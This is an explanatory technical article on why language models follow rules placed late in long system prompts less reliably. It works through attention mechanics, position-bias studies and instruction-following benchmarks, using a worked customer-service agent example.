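# Why language models skip instructions placed late in long system prompts

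## System prompts, and what it means for an instruction to come late

A system prompt is the text that a developer places at the start of a language model's input, before anything the user types. Developers use it to assign a persona, impose guardrails, fix the format of answers, and specify which tools the model can use and how to use them. In *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) say that a user prompt carries the immediate request, while system-level instructions set higher-priority constraints that should hold across interactions. They warn that the wording of a system prompt may be a poor proxy for the model's behaviour.

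Models read and write in tokens, units of text that are often a short word or part of one. A model writes one token at a time. Its context is everything it can read while writing: the system prompt, the conversation, the results of any tools, and its own output so far. The context window is the largest context the model accepts. Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2.6-Pro*, a data sheet on a model with a one-million-token window, equates that window with about 1,500 A4 pages. At that rate, a system prompt of 12,000 tokens would fill about 18 pages.

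Attention connects each new token to all this earlier text. For each token it writes, the model computes a weight for every token already in the context and blends information from them in proportion to those weights. A rule that gets very little weight when it applies has little influence on the output, even though its full text is in the context. The basic operation can draw on any earlier token, but architecture and training can make the weights favour some positions over others.

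An agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model writes a request to use a tool, such as a search of an order database. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the context. The model then reads the result and writes its next step. The loop repeats until the task is complete, and every turn makes the context longer.

Developers who give their agents very long system prompts report that the agents skip rules near the end. For example, an agent ignores a rating procedure, leaves out a required tool call, or keeps a request it should have passed on. In these omissions, the model skips a rule entirely rather than following it imperfectly. The usual measure is the compliance rate, the fraction of applicable cases in which the model follows a rule.

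People commonly blame an instruction's late position when a model skips it, but this explanation is mostly untested. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, lists position among the factors that practitioners assume matter, and notes that few controlled comparisons support their advice. Some of that advice favors late placement. Anthropic's 2024 guidance on long contexts, which McMillan cites, recommends putting instructions at the end of the prompt. Developers also lack a reliable count of the failures. A coding agent reads its standing rules from a configuration file when a session starts, but the file doesn't show whether the agent followed them, so a missed rule can go unnoticed unless other software checks for it.

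### Three meanings of "late"

In a constructed example, an online shop runs a customer-service agent on a 12,000-token system prompt with forty rules. The agent must rate each case by a fixed protocol (rule 38), call an identity check before any refund (rule 39), and route billing questions to a separate billing agent (rule 40). Rule 1, on the tone of replies, is at token 500, while rule 39 is at token 11,500.

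The identity check comes late in the list, and its list position, meaning its place among the prompt's other rules, stays the same however long the session lasts. Its context position, meaning its place in the whole context, changes as the context grows. When the session opens, the rule is 96% of the way through the context. After 60,000 tokens of conversation and tool results, the context is 72,000 tokens long and the rule is 16% of the way through. Its distance to generation, the number of tokens between the rule and the token the model is now writing, has grown from 500 to 60,500.

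| | Rule 1 (tone) | Rule 39 (identity check) |
|---|---|---|
| List position | 1st of 40 | 39th of 40 |
| Context position at the start | 4% | 96% |
| Context position after 60,000 more tokens | 0.7% | 16% |
| Distance to generation at the start | 11,500 tokens | 500 tokens |
| Distance to generation after 60,000 more tokens | 71,500 tokens | 60,500 tokens |

At the start of the session, rule 1 is 23 times as far from the model's output as the identity check, but by the end it is less than 1.2 times as far. So when a developer complains late in a session that the agent forgets "the rules at the end," those rules are by then early in the context and far from the model's output, like the rest of the system prompt.

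The figures can also rise again. When a context window fills, agents have commonly relied on compaction, which replaces earlier work with a summary. Each compaction can lose details, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September 2026. If compaction shrank the shop's 60,000 tokens to 5,000 and left the system prompt whole, the identity check would be 68% of the way through a 17,000-token context.

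A primacy effect means that a model follows or recalls earlier items better than later ones, and a recency effect means the reverse. People who complain about skipped rules are claiming a primacy effect in list position, which is compatible with a recency effect in context position. A study that finds one does not refute a study that finds the other, and much confusion comes from treating both as findings about "late" text.

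### Lost in the middle

The best-known evidence that position matters comes from tests of finding facts rather than following rules. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models 2,655 real Google queries, each with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which held the answer. The other passages were plausible decoys because a search system had picked them as the most relevant ones that lacked the answer. The researchers then changed the position of the passage with the answer and counted how often the output contained a correct answer.

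Given 20 passages, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 75.8% of the questions correctly when the passage containing the answer came first, 53.8% when it came tenth and 63.2% when it came last. The score for tenth place was slightly lower than the 56.1% the model got with no passages at all. These inputs averaged under 3,000 tokens, a quarter of the length of the shop's system prompt. A version of the same model with a context window four times as large produced almost the same U-shaped curve. Liu and colleagues compare this pattern to people's tendency to remember the first and last items of a list best.

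Their second task used almost no natural language. The model received up to 300 pairs of random identifiers and had to return the partner of a given one. Anthropic's Claude-1.3 did this almost perfectly wherever the pair was in the list, while GPT-3.5-Turbo did worst when it was in the middle. The researchers suspected that putting the question after the data was partly responsible. In models of this type, each token can attend only to the tokens before it, so a question at the end can't affect how the model processes the data. Stating the wanted identifier both before and after the list brought every model close to a perfect score, but doing the same with the Wikipedia questions barely changed the curve.

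Not every model showed the U-shaped pattern. Claude-1.3's scores with 20 passages ranged only from 55.9% to 60.1%, and the smallest of Meta's Llama 2 models showed only a recency bias. *HELMET* (2024) extended the test to 128,000 tokens and reported that models were generally biased toward the most recent text. In long inputs, they often did better with a fact in the middle than with one at the very start.

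It is doubtful how far these results apply to skipped rules, because in these tests a question tells the model what to look for, and a standing rule has no such cue. McMillan calls it "an always-on rule, not a query answer", and hypothesizes that the lost-in-the-middle effect is strongest where one question points to one passage. Customers' messages may still cue some of the shop's rules. A refund request will probably share a word with the identity-check rule, and a billing question with the routing rule, but nothing a customer writes is likely to call up the rating protocol. A model also needs a fact only once, but it has to apply a rule about every case each time, along with whichever of the other thirty-nine rules are relevant. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *The SIFo Benchmark*, considered it unclear whether position bias extends to instructions at all. In their small trial, which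 put six instructions in every possible order, the effect of order varied by model and by kind of instruction.

Language models have become much better at retrieval since 2023. The simplest test hides one sentence, the "needle", in a long unrelated text and asks the model to retrieve it. Earlier long-context models failed even at this, according to Mai and Attia's *HELM Long Context* (2025). Chroma's *Context Rot* reports that later models score almost perfectly, but cautions against inferring that they perform evenly across long-context tasks. In a harder test called MRCR, the model reads a long synthetic conversation in which a request recurs and must retrieve one specific instance, as LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* describes. In March 2026, *Long Context Benchmarks* gave scores for the eight-needle version, at or near one million tokens, of 76% for Claude Opus 4.6, 36.6% for GPT-5.4 and 24.5%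 for Gemini 3 Pro. Six months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% between 512,000 and one million tokens, and 100% between 256,000 and 512,000.

The shop's 72,000 tokens are well below either range. If an agent running on a model of this class pays a refund without the identity check, the reason is probably not that it couldn't find the rule. A developer who asked the agent for its refund policy would very likely get the text back. Retrieval scores don't measure whether the agent follows the rule when nobody asks about it.

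### What else could make a late rule fail

Suppose the shop's records show that the agent follows rule 1 in 95% of cases and the identity check in 70%. Position could explain the gap, but so could at least four other factors, and their effects tend to be hard to separate in a prompt in ordinary use.

When a developer keeps adding rules to the bottom of a system prompt and the newest one fails, the cause may be the number of rules rather than the new rule's position. If models follow every rule less well as the number of rules rises, they would also have followed that rule less well at the top. A test of position has to keep the number of rules fixed and move the rule.

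Session length makes it harder to compare rules placed early and late in the prompt, because the rules apply at different times. Tone matters from the first reply, but refunds tend to come up after the customer has explained the problem and the agent has looked up the order. By the time the agent has to check the customer's identity, the context is long and the agent has already done a lot of work. A fair comparison tests early and late rules at the same point in the session.

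A model may also skip a late instruction because it conflicts with an earlier one. Neumann and colleagues note that providers often patch their system prompts in response to problems. If someone appends each patch at the bottom, the late rules end up being largely exceptions to the early ones. Suppose rule 6 requires the agent to settle refunds in as few steps as possible, and rule 39 adds a step. The agent may omit that step because the rules conflict, and it might well still do so if the two rules changed places.

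Rules also differ in kind. A friendly tone applies throughout the conversation, while the identity check requires one action at one moment. The rating protocol may have several steps, and Chen and colleagues found that even the strongest models they tested did markedly worse on the later steps of a sequence in which each step depended on the one before. This difficulty with later steps would affect the protocol wherever the developer put it in the prompt. To separate the effect of a rule's position from the effect of its kind, a test has to put the same rule, word for word, in different places.

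McMillan's experiment shows how much control this takes. It held a configuration file at 250 lines and moved a one-line rule between lines 2, 63, 128, 187 and 250. Other runs varied the length of the file and the presence of a contradicting instruction, and the analysis tracked compliance throughout each session. The rule told a coding agent to begin every function it wrote or changed with a fixed comment. No model in the trials ever produced that comment without the file, so its appearance was evidence that the model was following the rule, and the rule was too simple for a model to misunderstand. McMillan acknowledges that this simplicity is also a limitation, because more demanding rules can fail through poor comprehension, conditional logic or reasoning over several steps, and a one-line comment involves none of these.

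## How a transformer weighs early and late text

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and revises these vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. It predicts the next token from the last token's vector after the final layer. Attention is the only step in which one token's vector can affect another's, so a rule in the system prompt can change the output only if attention carries information from the rule's tokens to that last position. Several parts of the design make this easier from some places in the context than from others, and different parts favor different places.

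### Queries, keys and values

In each layer, the model multiplies a token's vector by three matrices of learned numbers to get three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. Loosely, the query stands for the information that would help at this token, the key for the kind of information a token holds, and the value for the information itself. To decide how much token i takes from token j, the model computes a score s(i, j). This is the dot product of i's query and j's key, divided by √d, where d is the number of entries in each. The score is high when the query and the key point in similar directions. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights:

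weight(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / [exp(s(i, 1)) + exp(s(i, 2)) + … + exp(s(i, i))]

The output for token i is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. A layer has many heads, which do this calculation in parallel with different matrices.

Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. The weights always add up to 100% and none is exactly zero, so a longer context spreads them more thinly. Suppose the shop's agent is about to pay a refund, and one token of the identity-check rule scores 5 points higher than every other token, all of which score the same. That token gets 1.2% of the weight in a 12,000-token context and 0.2% in a 72,000-token one. With a 12-point lead, it would get 93% and 69%. Apart from the cut-off at i, this calculation doesn't depend on where the rule is, so a close enough match can get most of the weight at any position.

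### The causal mask and stacked layers

The sum in the formula stops at i because of the causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. In the shop's prompt, the tokens of rule 39 can attend to rules 1 to 38, but not the reverse. Every token can attend to the first token, which can attend only to itself.

If the last token attends equally to everything before it, a single layer gives early text no advantage, because every token has the same influence. The advantage comes from stacking layers. From the second layer on, the tokens the model attends to already contain a mixture of earlier ones. With three tokens and equal attention throughout, after one layer token 2 is half token 1 and half itself, and token 3 is a third of each. In the next layer, token 3 averages those mixtures and becomes 61% token 1, 28% token 2 and 11% token 3. A third layer makes it about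 79%, 18% and 4%.

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, extends this arithmetic to long prompts and any number of layers. Equal attention is roughly what an untrained model does, since random queries and keys match no better in one place than in another. Let x be a token's position as a fraction of the prompt. With two layers, its influence reaches the end through every token between x and 1, and a token at position z passes on a share proportional to 1/z. Adding up those shares from x to 1 gives ln(1/x). Each further layer repeats the sum, and after H layers the influence at x is

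(ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H−1)!

This averages 1 over the whole prompt, so a value of 3 means three times an equal share.

| Position x | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.00002 |

With two layers, the first tenth of the prompt already has 33% of the influence and the last tenth has 0.5%. Influence is lowest at the end, so the pattern is not U-shaped. If causal averaging were the only factor, it would fully explain the developers' complaint. At the start of the shop's session, two layers would give rule 1 about 75 times the influence of the identity check. After 60,000 more tokens, the ratio would be under 3, because both rules would be near the start of the context.

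Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that influence drifts towards the start of the text even when attention is unequal, as it is in trained models. They assume that the learned matrices stay within fixed bounds, which guarantees every visible token an attention weight of at least ε in every layer. Each layer therefore moves at least a fraction ε of the remaining influence to the first token, where it stays because the first token attends only to itself. After t layers, token j's share of the influence is at most a constant times (1 − (j−1)ε)^t, which approaches zero as t grows for every token except the first. Restricting each token to a sliding window of recent tokens slows this drift but doesn't prevent it.

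The proof covers attention-only models. The output of real models with 80 layers depends on more than the first token, so the proof must leave out something important.

### Residual connections

A transformer layer has a residual connection, which adds the output of attention to a token's existing vector instead of replacing it, so the token's earlier state carries forward directly.

In the three-token example, if each layer keeps half of the token's old vector and takes the other half from equal attention, then after two layers token 3 is 32% token 1, 24% token 2 and 44% itself. The last token's share has recovered and is now the largest, while the middle token's share is the smallest.

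In Chowdhury's formula, the residual connection adds a spike at the end of the prompt. If attention contributes a share α in each of H layers, the spike's size is (1−α)^H. Chowdhury tested the formula on a 24-layer Qwen2 model with random weights and 2,048-token inputs, by computing how much a small change to each input token would alter the final output. The predicted and measured influence of each position had a rank correlation of 0.99, so the U-shape in influence exists before training.

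In the trained version of the same network, averaged over 200 encyclopedia texts, the gap between the highest and lowest influence was about a thousandfold, up from about a hundredfold before training. Training also widened the peak at the end to cover the last 10–15% of tokens and added sharp local peaks where one document ended and another began.

The effect on late rules depends heavily on how far back that widened peak reaches. It covered 200 to 300 tokens in Chowdhury's test, but a test at one input length can't show whether the peak grows with the input. If it grows in proportion, it would start between tokens 10,200 and 10,800 of the shop's prompt and include the identity check at token 11,500. If it stays at 300 tokens, the identity check is outside it even before the customer types anything.

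*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) points out a more basic weakness in the untrained formula. Its spike at the end is one token wide, whereas trained models favour a broad stretch of recent text. The spike's size also depends heavily on α, which measures how much attention adds in each layer compared with what the vector already holds. After 24 layers, the spike is 29% at α = 0.05 but only about one in 17 million at α = 0.5.

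In a paper that first appeared in February 2026, Herasimchyk and colleagues estimated how much of each layer's output came from attention and how much from the residual connection, instead of assuming these shares. They studied ten trained models with 28 to 80 layers and up to 176 billion parameters. From the shares, they predicted how much each input token should influence the output, then compared this with the influence they measured. They defined the error as the average distance influence would have to move to turn the predicted pattern into the measured one, as a fraction of the input's length. Across 30 combinations of model and text collection, the error was 0.62 for the attention-only theory, 0.60 for a fixed half-and-half mixture, and 0.09 for their own prediction.

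The attention-only theory puts nearly all influence on the first token, so its error of 0.62 means that the average position of influence in these models is about 62% of the way through the input. At 2,048 tokens, the errors for the five models with the now-standard position encoding were between 0.67 and 0.76. Influence has a peak in early text, but overall these models lean towards recent text.

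The paper also replaces the collapse theorem with a more general one. Later tokens keep some influence if the contributions of attention, summed over all layers, stay finite as the network gets deeper, but everything still collapses onto the first token if the sum grows without limit. Any fixed positive share, including the one in Chowdhury's model, eventually leads to collapse. Real networks have a finite number of layers, so their behavior can't be predicted from the theorem alone. The explanation for real models depends on the measured shares, which leave enough of each token's own vector intact to preserve the influence of late tokens.

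An intervention supports this. The researchers multiplied the output of attention by 0.8 or 1.2 in every layer of six models and predicted how the influence of the first and last 26 tokens would change. Stronger attention should increase the influence of the first tokens, and weaker attention should increase the influence of the last. The influence changed in the predicted direction in all 24 cases, though four of the changes were too small to rule out chance.

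The U-shape isn't logically necessary, however. Herasimchyk and colleagues construct a three-token case that satisfies their general assumptions and gives the middle token 84% of the influence. They do show that the models they tested have broad, often U-shaped profiles, and that the architecture accounts for most of the shape.

### Rotary position encoding

So far, the only thing that tells a model about word order is the mask. Most recent open models add rotary position encoding, or RoPE, which changes the attention scores themselves. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each pair turns at its own speed. When the model then compares a query at position i with a key at position j, the two rotations partly cancel and only the difference i − j remains. For one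 pair, the score is proportional to

cos(φ − (i − j)θ)

where φ is the angle between the arrows before rotation and θ is the turn per token.

If the arrows start out aligned, the score is highest for neighbouring tokens and falls with distance, which is why people often describe RoPE as favouring recent text. How much it falls depends on θ. Wu and colleagues analyse the slowest pair, with a typical θ of about 1/10,000 of a radian. Its cosine is still 0.999 at a distance of 500 tokens and falls to 0.41 at 11,500. After half a turn, at about 31,400 tokens, the cosine starts to rise, and it is back to 0.97 at 60,500. Their proof that RoPE causes decay therefore assumes inputs too short for the pair to make half a turn. The slowest pair in the Qwen2 model in Chowdhury's experiments turns roughly a hundred times more slowly, so its cosine would hardly change across the shop's whole system prompt.

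Trained models also don't seem to use RoPE mainly for decay. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) examined Google's Gemma 7B and found that the model used the fastest pairs to build attention patterns tied to exact relative positions. It relied most on the slowest pairs, which the researchers suspect carry meaning. A mathematical analysis in *LLM Biases* (2026) concludes that RoPE can create a position bias but needn't favour either recent or early text. At the very start of training, RoPE has no effect on the average pattern, because random arrows are just as random after a rotation. Chowdhury's untrained network had the same U-shape with and without RoPE.

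Wu and colleagues describe a competition in which decay favours nearby text within each layer, while the mask favours early text across layers. The mask's effect should increasingly dominate as models get deeper. In small attention-only networks that they trained, adding layers strengthened the preference for early items, and RoPE weakened it only a little. However, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, measured how much each position contributes to next-word prediction at each layer of trained models, and found that the preference for recent text grew steadily from layer to layer, while the preference for early text was slight and shrank. These results don't flatly contradict Wu's theorem, because they describe successive layers of one network and the theorem compares whole networks of different depth. But they are a reason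 not to assume that depth simply favours early text.

RoPE and the causal mask depend on different kinds of position. RoPE depends only on the distance between two tokens, which for the token being written is the rule's distance to generation. Absolute position has to come from elsewhere, and *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) traces it to the causal mask and to what earlier layers have already written into the token vectors. The mask thus acts on context position. Neither mechanism encodes list position. If models follow the 39th of forty rules less often because it is the 39th, either its list position determines where it falls in the context, or the model learned in training to treat late list items differently.

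### Attention sinks

In trained models, many attention heads usually give a large part of their weight to the first token, whatever it is. Researchers call this an attention sink. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 30% of its attention on average. By that measure, 99% of the heads in Llama-3.2-3B and 93% of those in Llama-2-7B had one.

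The first token is unusual in three ways. It is often a special marker for the start of the text, it has the first position in the encoding, and the mask forces it to attend only to itself. Kiya and colleagues tested these properties separately. When they moved the start marker to 16th place in three models, a sink formed there, but the first place also kept one, though it was much weaker in Mistral-7B. Giving the first token a different RoPE position did not substantially reduce the sink in any of five models. Forcing an ordinary token in 16th place to attend only to itself raised the share of heads with a sink at that position from under 1% to 84% in Llama-2-7B and from almost zero to 51% in Qwen2-7B, but only from 4% to 15% in Mistral-7B. This probably happens because a token that attends only to itself takes in no information from other tokens, which leaves it with an unusual vector that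 later layers can single out.

A sink gets a large share of a head's attention, but this doesn't prove that the start of the prompt has the most influence on the output. A token contributes its attention weight multiplied by its value vector, and sinks have small value vectors. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that in five open-weight models they were 3 to 10 times shorter than typical ones in the same head. If a head gives the first token 65% of its attention and that token's value vector is a tenth of the usual length, the token adds 0.065 units to the output, while all the other tokens together add at most 0.35.

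The usual explanation is that softmax forces each head's attention weights to add up to 100%, even when no token holds anything useful for that head. Putting the weight on a sink with a small value does little harm. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which studies a different family of models called diffusion language models, explains the algebra: if most of the weight goes to short value vectors, their weighted sum is short too, and adding it leaves the token's vector almost unchanged. A survey, *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), reports the same association between sinks and small values across several studies. It also describes a modified softmax that adds 1 to the denominator, so the weights can add up to less than 100%. With that change, the first token's share of attention fell from 65% to 3.3%. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*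 that sinks are useful for a related reason, because they keep repeated averaging from blending all the tokens together.

So a large attention weight at the start of a system prompt is little evidence of whether the model follows the early rules. The sink sits on the first token, which is often a marker with no content. In the shop's prompt, rule 1 begins about 500 tokens later. Sinks also complicate the collapse theorem, which is based on attention weights alone, without the length of the values. For models with RoPE, Herasimchyk and colleagues included the values in their calculation, so a sink counts only as much as it adds to the output.

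### What training contributes

An untrained network can have a U-shaped influence profile, but it can't answer a question or follow a rule. Whether the profile leads to a difference in performance depends partly on what training rewards. Wu and colleagues trained small networks to read eight labelled items and give the label of the one that matched a query. Accuracy showed no U-shape when the matching item was equally likely to be in any position during training. The U-shape appeared only when the training examples put the matching item either first or last. The MIT News article *Unpacking the bias of large language models* presented the paper with less qualification, announcing that researchers had found the "root cause" of position bias.

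Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, extended this idea with two tasks from memory psychology. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. In free recall, the model had to return the whole list in any order, so every position mattered equally. In running span, it had to return only the last one to seven items.

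The models favored early items in free recall (a primacy effect) and late items in running span (a recency effect). When GPT-2 learned both tasks together, its accuracy on the full list became U-shaped, with items in the middle recalled least well. The larger Llama model still recalled nearly everything, but tended to begin its answers with items from either end of the list. The curves were similar when models filled in missing parts of a sequence, a task closer to ordinary language-model training, though Llama's was again much flatter.

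The recency effect needs little explanation, since the task rewarded attention to the end. The primacy effect is more surprising because free recall rewards all positions equally. To find out whether the architecture was responsible, the researchers gave the same task to two other kinds of network:

| Architecture | How it reads the list | Result on free recall |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder-only transformers (GPT-2, Llama 3.2) | Each token sees only earlier tokens | Near-perfect recall that starts from the beginning |
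| Recurrent network | One item at a time, with a running summary | Strong primacy effect |
| T5, an encoder-decoder transformer | Each token in the list sees the whole list | Flat, with no preferred starting point |

The recurrent network showed a primacy effect even though it has no masked attention layers. Like GPT-2, it processes text in one direction. T5, which does not, showed no primacy effect. These networks differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mask, but it is consistent with the idea that processing text in one direction favours the start.

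Salvatore and colleagues also disabled the attention layers with the strongest sinks. Free recall worsened most at the start of the list, and GPT-2's U-shape on the combined task disappeared, but performance on running span hardly changed. Sinks therefore seem to help these models use early items, even if a sink's own content is negligible. The intervention was imprecise, though, because it removed whole layers along with their sinks.

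The primacy effect in this study was also milder than skipping. The decoder-only models trained only on free recall returned almost every item, but they tended to begin with one from the start of the list. An agent with a similar preference might apply the shop's rules in order and still apply all forty.

If training demands shape the curve, different models should have different curves, and they did in the retrieval tests with Claude-1.3, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama 2. In that case, a developer also can't infer a model's position bias from its architecture alone, because two models with the same mask and number of layers could differ if one saw more training examples with the decisive instruction at the end.

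### From influence to following a rule

None of these theories is about instructions. Herasimchyk and colleagues took passages of web and encyclopedia text, computed how much a small change to each token would alter the probability of the predicted next word, and averaged the results. In ordinary prose, the next word usually depends heavily on the last few words. But a rule such as the identity check may have no effect on a thousand consecutive tokens and then determine which of two tools the agent chooses at the next one. An average over all tokens would barely reflect that effect, whether or not the agent obeyed the rule.

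A rule can matter even when the average influence of its position is low, because a close match between query and key can raise its attention score enough to outweigh any positional disadvantage. Training largely serves to create such matches. Chowdhury accepts this and doesn't claim that the measured influence equals retrieval accuracy. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link to task performance for future work. A standing rule often has no question pointing to it, so it could plausibly be more affected by the architecture's average tendencies than a fact in a retrieval test, but none of these papers tests this guess.

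The measurements also stop at 2,048 tokens, about a sixth of the length of the shop's system prompt.

Taken at face value, the theories predict a weak middle much more readily than a weak end. When the shop's session opens, the identity check is close to the favoured end, so the model should be more likely to skip a rule like rule 20, halfway down the list. If an agent skips the last rules on its first reply, these theories don't predict it, unless the favoured stretch at the end is so short that the customer's opening message already fills it.

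The prediction changes as the session grows. After 60,000 more tokens, the entire system prompt lies in the first 17% of the context. All forty rules are then in the part of the curve where influence falls from the start towards the middle, so each rule should have somewhat less influence than the one before it. A model with no bias towards early list items could therefore show a primacy effect across the rules, purely because of the text that came after the prompt. The theories can't convert that loss of influence into a compliance rate, and the drop between rule 1 and rule 39 could be too small for a developer to notice.

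## Whether later rules in a long list are followed less

The two studies with the longest lists found that models follow later rules less often than earlier ones. Studies with five to twenty rules found smaller effects, in both directions, or no consistent effect.

### Up to 500 keywords in one report

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark called IFScale, in which a model had to write a business report and each rule named one exact word to include. The words came from companies' annual filings, and a program searched the report for each of them. If a model returned a bare list of words, a refusal or an incoherent text, the researchers sent the prompt again.

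The lists grew from 10 to 500 rules in steps of 10, and each length had five runs, each with a new random sample of words. The researchers tested 20 models from seven providers, a few of them at two reasoning settings, for 23 sets of results. The best model overall, Gemini 2.5 Pro, included 98.4% of the words when there were 100 and 68.9% when there were 500. Some models stayed nearly perfect up to a threshold and then dropped, some declined steadily, and the weakest lost most of their accuracy by the time the lists reached 100 rules.

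To measure the effect of list position, the researchers split each list into thirds and divided the error rate in the last third by the error rate in the first. A ratio of 2 means the model missed late rules twice as often as early ones. Both thirds come from the same list, so the total number of rules is the same for both.

The ratio was low in short lists, peaked at around 150 to 200 rules, and fell beyond 300, mostly to between 1.0 and 1.5. It was above 1 in 21 of the 23 sets of results at 250 rules, and in all 23 at 500. Jaroslawicz and colleagues infer that models favor early rules most when lists start to become too long for them to follow reliably, and that failures are spread more evenly when lists are far too long. They say putting important rules first may therefore help, but less so in extremely long lists.

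At 10 rules, 15 of the 23 sets contained no errors, so they could not reveal a bias. Even at 100 rules, Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratio of 0.17, which suggests a strong recency effect, rests on about eight errors in 500 checks. The weaker models are more informative in short lists because they make enough errors to compare. Six of them missed more than a tenth of the words at 50 rules, and all six had ratios between 1.4 and 2.2. The researchers tabulated results for only five of the lengths they tested, and 50 is the closest of these to the shop's forty rules. At 50 rules, ten of the 23 sets had compliance of 99% or more, which leaves few errors that position could explain.

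The ratio of late to early error rates can't be large when errors are common. If a model misses 80% of the early rules, the ratio can't exceed 1.25, even if the model misses every late one. A scale based on odds avoids this ceiling. If p is the compliance rate, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the natural logarithm of the odds is the logit. Going from 50% to 73% compliance is a gain of about one logit, and so is going from 95% to 98%.

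The table below shows approximate compliance rates calculated from some of the published ratios, assuming that compliance in the middle third of each list matched the average for the whole list.

| Model | Rules | Error ratio | First third followed | Last third followed | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100 | 3.37 | 91% | 69% | 1.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 500 | 1.62 | 44% | 10% | 2.0 |
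| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 1.38 | 51% | 33% | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 500 | 1.07 | 13% | 7% | 0.7 |
| o3 (high reasoning) | 250 | 2.33 | 99% | 97% | 0.9 |
| o3 (high reasoning) | 500 | 1.69 | 72% | 53% | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 250 | 1.49 | 74% | 62% | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 500 | 1.11 | 47% | 42% | 0.2 |

The ratio falls in all four models, but the gap in logits clearly narrows only in Claude Opus 4. GPT-4.1 mini's ratio halves between 100 and 500 rules, but at 500 the model still follows roughly four times as many early rules as late ones. So the finding that the bias fades in very long lists results partly from measuring the bias as a ratio.

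Most errors in the long lists were omissions, where the model left the word out, rather than modifications, where it wrote a variant such as "accountable" for "accountability". At 500 rules, omissions made up between 80% and 97% of the errors in every set of results. This resembles the developers' complaint about skipped rules, but the task leaves little room for any other failure, because a report can't partly include a word the way an agent can partly follow a rating protocol.

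Late words may also go missing because a model that works through the list as it writes finishes the report before it reaches the end of the list. Given 500 words to include, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens. IFScale checks whether a word appears but not where, so the published results can't rule this explanation out. If it is correct, the results are less relevant to the shop's developer, because an agent doesn't work through its system prompt in order. The identity check applies when a refund comes up, whatever the agent has done about the other rules.

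All these models date from 2024 and 2025. The next section takes up a 2026 re-run of the benchmark.

### Separating a rule's place from the length of the list

Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, objects to tests of this kind because all the rules apply to one coherent report. Each new word has to fit into the same text as the others, so a longer list also makes the writing harder. Kutomanov's own experiment, from October 2026, uses text without meaning. The model receives a list of rules such as "lake -> stone" and then a stream of random one-syllable nouns, which it has to copy while swapping the listed words. No rule's replacement is another rule's target, so following one rule doesn't change what the others require. A program can determine the right word for every place in the answer, and each place where a rule applies counts as one trial.

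The study tested only GPT-4o mini, a small model that OpenAI released in July 2024. The model answered 2,958 requests containing lists of 1 to 256 rules and texts of 20 to 10,240 words, which produced 642,430 trials.

The 100th rule is always in a long list, but comparing lists of different lengths partly separates the effect of position from that of length, because the fifth rule can be the last of five or an early one among a hundred. Kutomanov also shuffled the rules so that no pair of words was systematically early or late. A regression estimated a separate effect, in logits, for each range of list lengths and each range of list positions. These ranges double in width, from the first rule alone up to rules 65 to 128. The regression also included the length of the text, how far into the answer the word came, the share of words that needed replacing, and the difficulty of each request.

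Compliance with rules 2 to 8 was at most 0.04 logits lower than with rule 1. After that the loss grew faster, by a factor of about 1.7 each time a rule's number doubled. For rules 65 to 128, it reached 1.05 logits (±0.12). A model that follows its first rule 95% of the time would therefore follow these late rules about 87% of the time, and one that follows its first rule 50% of the time would follow them 26% of the time. Compliance didn't recover at the end of the list, although the last rules are closest to the text.

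Doubling the length of the list also lowered compliance with every rule by 0.43 logits, regardless of the rule's position. A drop of that size would reduce a 95% compliance rate to about 92.5%. The drop was about the same for every doubling up to 128 rules.

In a list as long as the shop's, length would matter much more than position. Going from one rule to forty lowers compliance with every rule by about 2.3 logits. On Kutomanov's fitted curve, the 39th rule loses about another 0.6 logits because of its position, enough to lower a compliance rate of 95% to 91%. In the earlier example, the shop's agent followed rule 1 in 95% of cases and the identity check in 70%, a gap of 2.1 logits. If the agent were like GPT-4o mini and the rules were like word swaps, position would explain a little over a quarter of that gap. Both assumptions are large, so the estimate gives only a sense of scale.

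IFScale also included GPT-4o mini, so the two studies can be compared on one model. In IFScale's lists of 100 rules, the gap between the first and last thirds was roughly 0.8 logits, and Kutomanov's curve also predicts about 0.8. The agreement is partly luck, since the IFScale figure comes from only 500 checks. Still, the penalty for late rules is similar in two very different tasks, writing a business report and swapping nouns in a meaningless text.

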